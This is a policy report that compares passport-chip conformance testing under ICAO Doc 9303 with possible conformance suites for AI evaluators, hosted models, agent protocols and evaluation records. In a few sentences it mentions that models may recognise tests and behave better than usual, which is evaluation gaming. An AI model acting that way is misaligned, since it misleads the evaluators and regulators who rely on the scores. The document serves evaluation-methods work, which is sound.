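# Conformance Test Suites for AI Evaluation Standards, on the Model of Passport Chips

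## Passport chips, their readers and AI evaluations

A conformance test suite is a published, versioned set of checks for whether a product meets a written standard. Countries that issue passports with chips follow a standard called Doc 9303, and a laboratory can run a separate suite of tests on a chip before any traveller carries it to a border. The machines that read passports have their own suite. AI developers and government institutes run safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do harmful things or is inclined to do them. Two evaluators can test the same model and get different scores for reasons that have little to do with the model, which makes it hard for a regulator abroad to know what either score is worth. Agreeing on a standard and then writing tests for it, as was done for passports, could help, though how well this would work depends on the details of both fields.

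### Doc 9303

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has 193 member states. It became involved with passports because the Chicago Convention, its governing treaty, requires states to prevent unnecessary delays at the border and to adopt standard immigration procedures. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, the introductory part of Doc 9303, dates the work to 1968, when a panel began work on a machine-readable passport. The panel chose printed text because optical character recognition was already mature, reliable and cheap. ICAO published the first edition in 1980, and Australia, Canada and the United States issued the first passports based on it.

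The machine-readable part of such a passport is two printed lines with 88 characters in total, protected only by a few check digits, as Chareau, Velez and Riha explain in *Testing ePassport Readers using TTCN-3* (2011), a white paper from the European standards body ETSI. A chip can hold much more data, in sixteen groups that include a facial photograph and, in some countries, fingerprints. It has no battery and draws power from the reader's signal from up to ten centimetres away. ICAO's experts began work on biometrics and data storage in 1998, finished in a hurry after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and included the chip specifications in the sixth edition in 2006. The current edition, the eighth, dates from 2021, and a ninth is being drafted.

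In 2005 ICAO's member states agreed that they must all issue machine-readable passports by 2010. The requirement covered the printed lines, and the chip stayed optional. Most states adopted the chip anyway. ICAO counts more than 140 states and other bodies that issue passports with chips, and over a billion such passports in circulation.

### What happens at the border

A passport reader, which ICAO calls an "inspection system", is the hardware and software that reads and verifies a passport's chip. It cannot verify a chip until the country that runs it has obtained data from the country that issued the passport. ICAO's *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates* names three kinds of data: a certificate from the issuing state's central signing authority, certificates for the state's document signers, and lists of certificates the state has revoked.

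A state signs passports using pairs of keys. It makes signatures with the private key, which it guards closely, and anyone may use the public key to check them. In the chain that ICAO describes, the state's central key signs a certificate for a working key, called the document signer, and the working key signs the data on each passport. Good practice is to replace the working key after three months or 100,000 documents, whichever comes first, to limit the damage if somebody steals one.

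With the certificates in place, the check runs as follows.

1. The reader scans the printed lines and derives an access key from them. ICAO gives the reasoning: a traveller who hands over an open passport has agreed to let the officer see what is in it, and a stranger with an antenna in the queue has no such permission.
2. Reader and chip open a protected session. The older method, Basic Access Control, is vulnerable to eavesdropping, and a stronger one known as PACE is replacing it. Identity Week, a trade publication, reports that issuing states must support PACE from 1 January 2027 and stop issuing chips with the old method a year later. Readers will have to handle both until 2038.
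3. The reader copies the data files. Fingerprints, where a chip holds them, need a further authorisation from the issuing state.
4. The reader checks the signature on the data against the document signer's certificate, and that certificate against the one from the state's central authority. ICAO calls this passive authentication.
5. An officer or an automatic gate compares the data from the chip with the printed page.

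ICAO expects passive authentication at a minimum. This check shows which state signed the data, and it fails if even one character has changed since. A cloned chip will pass, because an exact copy carries an equally valid signature, and ICAO notes that the mechanisms that catch clones are optional. The check also cannot reveal that a passport office gave the document to the wrong person. Similarly, a signature on a report about an AI model would prove who issued the report and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the evaluation was any good.

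States also have to share certificates. They can exchange them bilaterally, but 140 issuers make 9,730 possible pairs, so ICAO has run a shared Public Key Directory since 2007. Joining is voluntary, and participants pay a fee. ICAO (2026) reported 107 participants in April.

The receiving state decides what the officer does with the outcome, and ICAO expects no two states to have exactly the same procedures. A passport whose chip cannot be read remains valid, and ICAO advises inspecting it and its holder more closely. The common standard, though backed by a treaty and half a century of work, governs the technical exchange and leaves the decision at the desk to each country. A standard for AI evaluations that obliged governments to reach the same verdict on a model would therefore go further than the passport standard ever has.

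### Testing the product and vouching for the tester

Doc 9303 has thirteen parts, and two competent engineers can read the same clause and build chips that behave differently. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) thought that safeguarding interoperability between passports and readers might be the greatest challenge in introducing electronic travel documents. In 2005, when the chip specifications were still in separate technical reports and not yet part of Doc 9303, BSI published a guideline of interoperability test specifications, TR-03105. The guideline has parts for chips and parts for readers. Both separate the lower layers of communication, which cover the radio link and message transport, from the upper layers, which cover commands and data.

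ICAO likewise keeps its tests outside Doc 9303. Its reader tests, in *RF and Protocol Testing* (2025), are now at version 3.0. But Doc 9303 contains no specifications for readers, as Rajeshkumar, convener of the international working group that supports ICAO on passports, points out in the slides *ISO Update*. ICAO's *TAG/TRIP/5 Report* (2025), the record of a meeting of its advisory group, mentions a new part on readers that should eventually close the gap. Until then, a manufacturer whose reader fails a test can fairly ask which requirement it broke. Many AI benchmarks also produce scores without an agreed requirement behind them.

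Outsiders tend to confuse four activities that involve these documents. One is conformance testing, in which a manufacturer sends a new passport chip to a laboratory. The laboratory runs the published test cases on dedicated equipment under controlled conditions. Chareau and colleagues put the number of cases in the hundreds and stress how much control the tester has, including the ability to provoke an error on purpose and observe the response. In their own project, they ran fifty of BSI's reader tests on a large set of readers and concluded that the vendors still had improvements to make.

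The manufacturer may also take its chip to an event where participants test every passport with every reader. Protocolbench's *Interoperability Test during SDW in May 2016* (2016), an announcement of one such event, calls this crossover testing. Ten passports and ten readers make a hundred pairings. A failed pairing shows that there is a problem, but not which of the two products is at fault. A successful pairing can mislead, since a passport and a reader built on the same misreading of Doc 9303 will work together.

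Neither trial gives the manufacturer certification, which is a third party's formal statement that the product meets the standard. BSI takes applications for certification to parts 2 to 5 of its guideline. Accreditation applies to the laboratory. An accreditation body examines whether the laboratory is competent to carry out specified tests, for example against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation does not show that the chips a laboratory tests meet the standard.

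### The International Network

AI evaluation has no counterpart to Doc 9303. The nearest thing is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The members set up the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, at which Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise in which members tested AI agents.

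The Network has none of ICAO's treaty powers. It publishes advice, and its members pursue their own aims. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, announced that the US member would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. The Network's first best-practice document appeared in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British member, the AI Security Institute (AISI), names agent evaluations as a priority for future work.

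That first document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is addressed to third-party evaluators and covers evaluations in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It leaves out several things a safety regulator would want to know about: attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of what is specific to testing agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. The document mostly covers capability testing, and even there nearly every sentence uses "should" or "should consider", though an evaluator cannot fail to conform to a suggestion to consider something.

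### The parts of an AI safety evaluation

The guidance is still a good outline of what goes into an evaluation. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into company networks.

An AI evaluation starts from a claim, for example that the model cannot find exploitable flaws in ordinary web software. Before testing, the evaluator has to define the claim precisely enough to limit what anyone may conclude from the result. The evaluator then needs items, the individual questions or problems put to the model. Some are multiple choice, while others are open-ended and need a rubric, a written guide to how answers are marked. An evaluator who adjusts the prompts to get the best out of a model should not do so on the items that produce the final score. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent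 for the reported result. With a set of 500 problems, the score would then rest on 100 to 150 of them.

The model and its settings involve several choices, including the version, how much reasoning the model may do, whether its safeguards are on, and which company serves it. Two providers can offer the same underlying model with materially different capabilities because one has compressed it or shortened the input it accepts. Answers also vary from run to run, even with the randomness setting at zero. The system under test may include more than the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on whole applications, because those are what people use.

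The harness is the software that sends the items to the model, gives it any tools it needs and collects the answers. Inspect and Moonshot are ready-made harnesses. The grader, which may be a person, a program or a second model, then marks each answer. If the grader is a model, the Network wants the evaluator to check a representative sample of its marks against human judgement.

Evaluators can turn the same marks into different scores without noticing that their methods differ. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30 per cent of independent attempts, and the evaluator allows five attempts at each problem. The average over attempts is 30 per cent. If one success in five is enough, a rule known as pass@5, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If at least three of the five must succeed, it is about 16 per cent. For a claim about break-ins, the 83 per cent figure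 may well be the one that matters, since an attacker can often try again.

For the last step, the report, the Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, including the grader's, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every relevant setting. Without these records, nobody can tell later which of the three figures they are looking at. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, calls good reporting a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight.

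### Three degrees of interoperability

People who call for interoperable evaluations may have any of three things in mind, and each asks more than the one before.

1. Exchange: evaluators record their results in one format, so that another organisation's software and staff can read them.
2. Repetition: another evaluator who does the same work on the same model gets the same result, within a stated margin.
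3. Acceptance: an authority relies on somebody else's result without repeating the work.

Passports have all three, at least for the chip. A reader in Lisbon can parse a file written in Canberra. Any reader that works correctly and has the right certificates gets the same result when checking the same signature. The officer in Lisbon does not ask for the traveller's birth certificate, because the Australian passport office has already established the traveller's identity.

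In AI evaluation, a shared format, reproducible results and acceptance by other countries can easily occur without one another. Two institutes might use the same log format and still report different scores because one of them tested with the safeguards off. A small country might accept a foreign result that it lacks the staff to repeat, and a larger one might refuse a reproducible result because its law requires a domestic test.

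The Network's efforts so far mostly concern repetition. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members had agreed by early 2026, including that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. On exchange, members like the idea of report templates but have not settled how flexible they should be. Accepting one another's results is not among the agreed points or the open questions.

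## Choosing what to test: the model, the evaluator or the record

Test writers must first decide what the laboratory will examine. Passports needed several suites because a passport system includes several products. Part 3 of ICAO's *RF Protocol and Application Test Standard for eMRTD* (2023) covers chips. (The part numbers of the test documents are unrelated to the thirteen parts of Doc 9303.) The laboratory needs one finished passport and almost any contactless reader. It checks whether the chip responds correctly to commands and whether the data files have the prescribed layout. Part 4 covers readers, which are tested with a simulator in place of a passport. Part 5 of ICAO's test standard (2022) covers certificates and lists of revoked certificates, which are files and can be tested with just a computer.

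The physical tests come from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that publish jointly. *Test methods for machine readable travel documents (MRTD) and associated devices* (ISO/IEC, 2018) describes how to stress a passport book and measure the effects. A second part (ISO/IEC, 2021) covers the radio interface of both passports and readers, including how static electricity affects a passport and the strength of the field a reader produces.

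This division makes failures easier to trace. Part 3 assumes that the radio link already works, so when a chip fails, its manufacturer knows to look at the software rather than the antenna. Applicants also need different tests; a government signing authority, for example, has no use for a test of airport gates.

### Three things to test in AI

An AI evaluation also has parts that a laboratory could examine separately.

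1. The model as served is the model that customers reach through a particular company, with that company's software and settings. A pass would show that it behaves like a reference version of the same model. This serves repetition, since two evaluators can hardly expect the same result if they have tested different things.
2. The evaluator is the organisation that runs the evaluation, together with its procedure and software. A pass would show that it follows the agreed procedure and gets the right result wherever the right result is known. This also serves repetition, and it would give a foreign authority some grounds for acceptance.
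3. The evaluation record consists of the logs and the report. A pass would show that the record is complete, readable and consistent. This serves exchange.

### The evaluator as a passport reader

In this comparison, the model corresponds to the chip and the evaluator to the reader. A reader puts an object that somebody else made through a fixed procedure and reports a result that other people rely on. An evaluator does the same with a model. Part 4 is therefore the closest precedent if the aim is to make evaluations comparable.

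Testing a reader is more awkward than testing a chip because the reader starts and controls the exchange. A laboratory can send commands to a chip and check its responses, but it has to give a reader something to read. In ICAO's set-up, a simulator acts as the passport. It can take on different configurations, produce faults on purpose and log every command it receives. A test engineer places it on the reader and notes what the reader reports. The test cases do not depend on how any particular reader works inside. Many of them use a defective passport, such as one whose chip and printed page give different names, because good passports alone would not expose a reader that accepts everything.

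A laboratory could test an AI evaluator in much the same way, even without agreement on what makes a model dangerous. It could put a stand-in, a program with scripted answers, at the network address the harness uses to reach the model. Suppose the procedure calls for five attempts at each item, and the stand-in solves half of the items on exactly two attempts and the other half on none. The correct score is 20 per cent if the standard specifies the average over attempts, 50 per cent if one success is enough, and zero if three are required. The laboratory could also check the stand-in's log for altered items or wrong settings.

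That is also its weakness. A passport reader compares data with a specification, so Part 4 could use Doc 9303 to define what was wrong with each simulated passport. Nobody has a full specification of a safe model. A laboratory can plant a known behaviour and see whether the evaluator finds it, but it cannot list everything a dangerous model might do. The suite could therefore show that an evaluator measures correctly, but not whether it measures the right things. A scripted stand-in is also a poor test of how well an evaluator can draw out a real model's best performance, which takes skill with prompts and tools.

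The comparison still holds, but more narrowly. Passport readers have a similar limit when a passport has been issued to the wrong person. Although Doc 9303 had no part devoted to readers, Part 4, the test document, set a minimum for them, which ICAO calls the "standard inspection procedure". Every reader must be able to read passports that use either access method or none, and must verify the signature on the data. Other abilities, such as catching cloned chips, belong to optional profiles, which are named sets of features with their own tests. AI institutes could likewise agree on a minimum evaluation procedure and test evaluators against it well before they agree on what a safe model is.

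### Whether a hosted model is the real one

The most developed AI checks test models as served, because customers directly encountered differences between hosts. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so any company with the hardware can offer the model. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same competition mathematics problems to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts, 32 times on each. The median score was 93.3 per cent on six hosts, 80 per cent on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent on CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models (Willison, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, 2025). Azure's software was out of date and ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3 per cent. An institute that tested the model on Azure before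 the fix would have underestimated its score by 13 points and had no reason to suspect the error.

Willison wanted a conformance suite for hosts, and then learned that OpenAI had already published a compatibility test. Kundel (2025), in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, describes a script that sends the host requests that call for a tool, then checks whether the model chose the right one and whether the response has the right format. A successful host should have no invalid requests and score above 90 per cent on both pass@k and pass^k, a stricter measure that counts a problem only if all k attempts succeed. Kundel calls the test a quick check for major faults and warns that it does not guarantee an accurate implementation. For more certainty, Kundel recommends running whole benchmarks and looking for results "similar" to OpenAI's, a term that a conformance test would have to define numerically.

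Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* has such a number. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of its own service. The main question is whether the model calls a tool on the same occasions. Let P be the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. The score is then

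F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Even Moonshot's own service does not reach 100 per cent, because the model's answers vary. The service averaged 84 per cent over repeated runs of one version, Kimi K2 0905, and Moonshot set the acceptable level at 80 per cent. A separate measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format.

In the November 2025 results for that version, two of fourteen outside deployments scored below 80 per cent on F1. One, Groq, scored 69.5 per cent even though all 1,042 of its tool calls had the correct format. Six others passed on F1 but got the format wrong in about a quarter of their calls. A single combined score would have hidden both problems.

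A failed test can also lead to repairs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's run of Moonshot's test on vLLM, an open-source package for serving models. The run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM was dropping a setting that prompts the model to begin its reply, converting empty messages into a form the model's template could not handle, and rejecting tool calls with slightly irregular labels. Moonshot had to change its published template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, so the fault was on both sides. The count of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

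Outside hosts were therefore trying to match the published model plus some software that Moonshot had not released. Passports avoid this problem because no country's passport is the reference for the others. The problem would be worse with closed models, because only the developer has the original and an outside laboratory would need its help to make any comparison.

Moonshot AI has since expanded the test. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, most aimed at a particular kind of hosting fault. Long mathematics answers, for example, reveal compression damage that shorter benchmarks miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is affordable for most institutes. But none of the checks covers refusals or other safeguards, so a host could pass them all with the safeguards switched off. A safety evaluator would need to add its own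 checks.

### Conformance suites for agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. It is a better parallel to Doc 9303 than the hosting checks because its tests are based on a written specification, not on one company's service. Its *MCP Conformance Test Framework* also divides the work as ICAO does, testing clients (the applications that want to use a tool) against a simulated server and servers (which provide the tool) against a simulated client.

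MCP needed the tests because programmers had implemented the same English text in many programming languages. Small differences in behaviour between these implementations undermine compatibility, according to a conference abstract by Carleton (2026), who works on the protocol at Anthropic. The project now sorts its software libraries into three tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a top-tier library to pass all the required tests and a second-tier library to pass 80 per cent. A top-tier library that keeps failing even one test for four weeks may lose its place. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Java SDK Conformance Test Validation Results*, the Java library passed 40 of 40 server tests, three of four client scenarios and 14 of 15 authorisation scenarios.

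A change to the Model Context Protocol's observable behaviour now needs a test before it can become final. If a test contradicts the specification, the protocol's rules treat the test as wrong. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents, also has a test suite. The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* selects tests according to what an agent declares it can do. ICAO's implementation conformance statement, a form on which an applicant lists the optional features of its chip or reader, serves the same purpose.

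These suites are possible because the requirements they test concern messages that another program can observe. Those requirements have little to do with whether an agent behaves well. An agent that deletes a company's customer database will conform to MCP as long as its messages are valid. For safety evaluations, the main benefit of the suites is that a low score is less likely to come from a broken connection between the model and its tools.

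### Testing the record

Part 5 is the nearest precedent for testing an evaluation record. ICAO's certificate tests make three kinds of comparison, all of which would work for AI.

- They compare a field with a written requirement. A certificate's serial number must be a positive integer of at most 20 bytes. An evaluation record might have to state the exact model version.
- They compare fields within a file. In a country's root certificate, the issuer and the subject must match. In an evaluation record, the number of logged answers should equal the number of items times the number of attempts, and the score should follow from the marks.
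- They compare one file with another. A document signer's certificate must name the authority whose certificate vouches for it. A laboratory could check the model version in an evaluation record against the developer's list of releases.

None of this requires access to the model, so a regulator with a small budget could do it. The test writers would first have to choose a format. Obvious candidates are the logs from the Inspect harness and Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results.

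Part 5 leaves out any test that requires all of a state's certificates, such as checking that a serial number is unique. The same gap would matter more in AI, because an evaluator could run an evaluation ten times and publish only the most favorable run, and the record of that run would pass every test. Catching this would require outside knowledge of the other nine runs, for instance from a register in which evaluators enter each run before it starts.

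### What a pass leaves out

A chip that passes Part 3 is not necessarily secure. ICAO restricts the document to functional aspects and puts security features out of scope. The suite does test the access-control protocols, including whether the chip withholds its data from a reader that has not completed the required steps, but it does not test how well the chip would withstand a determined attacker. The 2023 version also dropped an earlier set of robustness tests.

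Similarly, an AI evaluator may follow the procedure perfectly and still get a misleading result if the developer trained the model on the test items, or if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A conformance suite that uses scripted stand-ins for models would not detect either problem.

Pass rates can mislead in a simpler way, because they don't show how many tests were run. The *Provider Compatibility Matrix* for Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications, lists test results for six model providers. All six have a perfect pass rate, but OpenAI passed 133 tests, the full set, while Amazon's Bedrock passed 27 and Ollama passed two. Anyone who read only the pass rates would think the six were equally compatible.

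ICAO deals with part of this by listing, near the front of the document, what a version does not cover. The list in Part 3 includes migration to a newer format for biometric data. Test results for AI evaluators should come with a similar list, along with the version of the suite, the profiles the applicant declared and the number of tests the laboratory ran.

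## Turning evaluation guidance into test cases

To test an evaluator, a laboratory needs requirements rather than advice, each definite enough that two technicians watching the same run would agree on whether the evaluator had met it. Doc 9303 already set out much of what a passport chip must do, but the engineers who wrote the passport tests still had to turn its prose into instructions that a technician could carry out. They borrowed a method for doing this from telecommunications.

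### The ISO/IEC 9646 method

ISO/IEC 9646 is an international standard on how to write conformance tests, originally for network protocols. Chareau and colleagues applied it to passport readers in the prototype test system that ETSI built with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre between January 2010 and August 2011. The method has three main steps.

1. Collect the requirements from the standard and sort them.
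2. Write a test purpose for each test. The purpose covers what the laboratory will check, what must be true before it starts and what counts as a pass, but not how to run the test. One requirement may need several purposes.
3. Write a test case for each purpose, with steps detailed enough to carry out.

The first step was harder than usual because the requirements for passports and readers were scattered across many documents. ETSI normally writes tests for a single protocol standard, so the team had to adapt the method. AI test writers would have the same problem. On agents alone, the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers to four other publications.

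Separating the test purpose from the test case lets people agree on what to check before they decide on equipment. For example, the purpose "Check that the evaluator did not tune its prompts on the items behind the reported score" could stay the same through several generations of evaluation software. ETSI has a formal notation for test purposes, TPLan, which reduces the risk of misreading and lets a program check the syntax.

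For the third step, the team wrote its test cases in TTCN-3, a programming language made for testing. It picked the 50 cases that it thought would most efficiently cover TR-03105 Part 5, BSI's guideline for readers, rather than attempting the whole guideline. The simulated passport caused much of the difficulty. Because the reader leads the exchange, the simulator had to be able to answer any request, and it had to encrypt and decrypt messages as a real chip would. Where a reader had no interface for reporting its result to the test system, a human tester followed prompts on a screen. The team needed four validation campaigns before it trusted the prototype, so the 50 cases took 20 months. An AI project should expect similar effort for its stand-in models, though once a simulator works, every later case can use it.

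Writing tests also exposes gaps in the standard. The release log at the front of Part 3, ICAO's tests for chips, has some examples. In 2006 the working group redefined 21 tests on reading files because the specification did not settle what happens at the end of a file. In 2018 it deleted a test that required chips to reject unknown data objects, because no such rule existed. AI evaluators would often write sensible tests for requirements that don't exist, because they have strong opinions about good practice and few agreed rules.

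### One passport test, field by field

The test cases are short. A good example is ISO7816_B_01 in ICAO's *RF and Protocol Testing Part 4* (2025), which covers tests for readers. It concerns Basic Access Control, the older access method. The reader and chip each attach an authentication code to their messages, a short value that only a holder of the access key can compute. If the code on the chip's reply is wrong, either the chip does not have the key or somebody has altered the reply, and the reader should stop.

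| Field | Content of ISO7816_B_01, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Test ID | ISO7816_B_01, the first case in the unit on Basic Access Control |
| Purpose | Verify that the reader notices when the chip fails to authenticate itself. The reader must not read the protected data |
| Version | 1.0 |
| Reference | Doc 9303, Part 11 |
| Profile | Standard inspection procedure |
| Preconditions | The simulator holds the default passport with Basic Access Control, with one change: it adds 2 to the last byte of the key for the authentication code. The reader is ready |
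| Test scenario | 1. Place the test page on the reader. 2. Start the inspection, unless it starts by itself. 3. The simulator replies with a wrong authentication code |
| Expected result | The reader indicates that the inspection failed |

The case contains only one fault. ICAO prescribes the rest of the passport in detail, from the signature algorithms to each printed character of the entry for Erika Mustermann, the fictitious holder, so two laboratories can present the same passport. In the next case the simulator corrupts the encryption key, and in the one after that it uses the wrong keys and rejects the reader. All three cases have the same expected result, but a manufacturer whose reader fails only one of them knows roughly where to look for the defect.

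A passport reader that rejected every passport would pass all three tests. ICAO guards against this with positive cases, including one that loads the same default passport without the fault and requires the inspection to succeed. An AI suite also needs to pair negative cases with positive ones. Otherwise, an evaluator that labelled every model dangerous would get a perfect score for detecting planted behaviour.

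The case also has flaws that would be easy to copy. Under its stated purpose, the reader must not read the protected data, but the expected result covers only what the reader reports. ICAO reserves the simulator's log for analysing failures, so if the test is applied literally, a machine that reports a failure but keeps copying the data would pass. The case cites a whole part of Doc 9303, which is little help to a manufacturer who wants to dispute the verdict. Erika Mustermann's passport expired on 31 October 2023, two years before ICAO published this version of the tests. Unless the laboratory sets its clock back, a reader that rejects expired passports could pass the negative cases for the wrong reason and fail the positive ones. AI test writers would do well to cite the exact clause and write an expected result that covers everything in the purpose.

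### Profiles and the conformance statement

Readers have different features, and it would be unfair to fail one for lacking an optional feature. ICAO has ten profiles for readers. The standard inspection procedure is mandatory, and the other nine cover features such as Chip Authentication and Active Authentication, which are two ways to detect a cloned chip, and checking the encoding of the photograph file. The laboratory runs only the tests for the profiles the applicant declares on the implementation conformance statement.

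In chip testing, the applicant also uses the form to supply values that the laboratory could not guess, such as the country's signing certificate and a key reference that the chip should reject. One test needs the identifier of a valid algorithm that the chip does not support. If the chip supports every algorithm, ICAO treats the test as not applicable.

A pass thus means that the product does what its maker declared, and a maker can avoid a difficult test by leaving a feature off the form. This does little harm with passport readers, because a border agency can check the form before buying and see that a reader will not detect clones. An AI evaluator that failed to declare that it uses a language model as a grader would escape every test of the grader, and a foreign regulator might not notice the omission. The laboratory should compare the declaration with the evaluator's logs, which would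 show any calls to a grading model.

The mandatory profile of an AI suite might cover what every evaluation needs: complete logs, a record of the model version, separate items for tuning and scoring, and correct arithmetic. Optional profiles could cover model graders, human graders, repeated attempts, tools, and self-hosted models. On the form, the applicant would list the models its harness can connect to and state its rule for combining several attempts into one score. Profiles would also let the suite start small. For example, the Network's document leaves out agents, and test writers could add a profile for them once there is a text to test against.

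### How strict to be

The standard often permits several behaviours, and test writers have to decide whether to accept them all. The passport tests contain a well-documented example, whose consequences took a few years to emerge.

A chip answers each command with two status bytes that indicate whether the command worked. Doc 9303 often requires a chip to refuse a command without specifying which error code to return. Where it does specify the code, ICAO tests for that exact value. Otherwise, the laboratory checks only that the code belongs to the right category in ISO/IEC 7816-4, the general standard for chip-card commands. The "checking error" category includes every code whose first byte is between 67 and 6F in hexadecimal, so 9 × 256 = 2,304 answers are acceptable. The chip still fails if it returns any data with such an error or uses a manufacturer's private code outside the ISO ranges.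 The first draft, of November 2005, was stricter, but the working group relaxed the check on status codes in March 2006, in the same revision that introduced profiles.

This freedom doesn't harm interoperability, because any of the 2,304 codes signals to the reader that the chip has refused, but it can compromise privacy. For *Fingerprinting Passports* (2008), Richter, Mostowski and Poll sent commands to passports from ten countries without first opening a protected session. The chips did not reveal their data, but the pattern of their replies differed from country to country. A stranger who got an antenna close enough to a closed passport could work out the holder's nationality without the key.

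*A Traceability Attack against e-Passports* (Chothia and Smirnov, 2010) describes a way to recognise an individual passport. The attacker records one message that a legitimate reader sends to the target's passport, and later replays it to any passport that comes near. A chip first checks the message's authentication code, then checks a random number inside the message that should be new for every session. Other people's passports have different keys and reject the message at the first check, while the target's passport accepts the authentication code and rejects the old number. French passports returned a different error code for each rejection, so the reply identified the target. Passports from several other countries returned the same error code for both, but took measurably longer to reply when the first check had succeeded, which was enough to identify the target.

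Stricter tests would have helped only in part. A single fixed code would have closed the French leak and removed some of the differences between countries, but a laboratory that checks only status codes cannot detect a delay. Each fixed value also forces some manufacturers to change a product that already works. A reasonable rule is to leave a choice open only after asking who can observe it and what they could do with that information.

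In AI evaluation, many open choices affect the score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses the remaining 20. An evaluator that counts refusals as wrong reports 60 per cent, while one that leaves them out reports 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. The Network advises evaluators to look for unintended refusals in the logs but sets no rule for counting them. A conformance suite should be strict about this, because the two figures could lead a regulator to different decisions and neither would look wrong in a report.

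Prompt format is a harder case. Uniform error codes would have protected travellers by making passports look alike. But if all evaluators had to use one prompt format, a model might recognise a test by its format, and the Network warns that models may behave differently when the input contains signs of a test. It would probably be better to standardise how evaluators score the answers and let them vary the wording of the questions.

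### Which AI texts contain testable requirements

ICAO uses "shall" for an absolute requirement and "should" for a recommendation that one may set aside for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. By these definitions, the Network's document consists almost entirely of recommendations. One of its few uses of "must" sets a requirement that no laboratory could verify. Under it, evaluators who want to know typical performance "must ensure that the performance they observe reflects" what the model would do in practice.

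If the members agreed to replace "should" with "shall", some clauses could be tested almost immediately. For example, the Network writes that the sets of items used for exploration, for tuning and for the reported score "should be disjoint". A laboratory can compare the three lists of item numbers, and any overlap is a failure. Near-identical items with different numbers would need a further rule. The clauses on records are as easy to test, since the laboratory only has to check whether each required detail is in the file.

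Other clauses need rewriting before they can become test cases. The Network's rule that a model grader's marks should be "validated against human judgements" on a representative sample does not specify how many answers to sample, how many people should mark them, how often the grader must agree with those people or what happens if it does not. A testable version might require two people to mark 100 answers drawn at random and the evaluator to publish the rate of agreement. Those numbers are arbitrary, but somebody has to choose them, and institutes with small budgets will want smaller ones.

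Other clauses require judgement. The Network asks evaluators to consider "whether the evaluation measures the intended construct", for example whether a test of chemistry questions reveals anything about the ability to make a weapon. A laboratory could confirm that the report has a section on this, but that would not show whether the argument in it is good. Some clauses can be tested only in part. Evaluators should "document and justify" their randomness settings, and a laboratory can test for the documentation but not for the quality of the justification.

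The clauses that are easy to test are mostly about record-keeping, and the clause on constructs arguably matters more to a safety regulator than all of them together. A suite built only from the easy clauses would reward good record-keeping. The Network sees the same danger in automated grading, which can push evaluators "towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". Because judgement cannot be turned into a test case, an expert reviewer can assess the argument instead, and the certificate should state which parts of the evaluation the tests covered and which parts a person assessed.

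The document is also limited in scope. It does not cover how to interpret results, how to build a new evaluation, or a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measurement of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. By that definition, the Network has not yet published any best practice on safety evaluations. Governments usually count tests of dangerous capabilities as safety evaluations too, and the document is of some use for those.

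Another candidate, NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated benchmarks, is more detailed, and AISI describes the Network's document as building on it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on an initial draft until 31 March 2026, and the Network was still citing that draft in July. NIST observes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and wants their adoption to be voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also describes the draft's practices as voluntary. Because the NIST and Network documents are so closely related, agreement between them on a practice is weaker evidence of international consensus than it might appear. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the preliminary consensus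 reflected many of the American member's efforts, including this draft.

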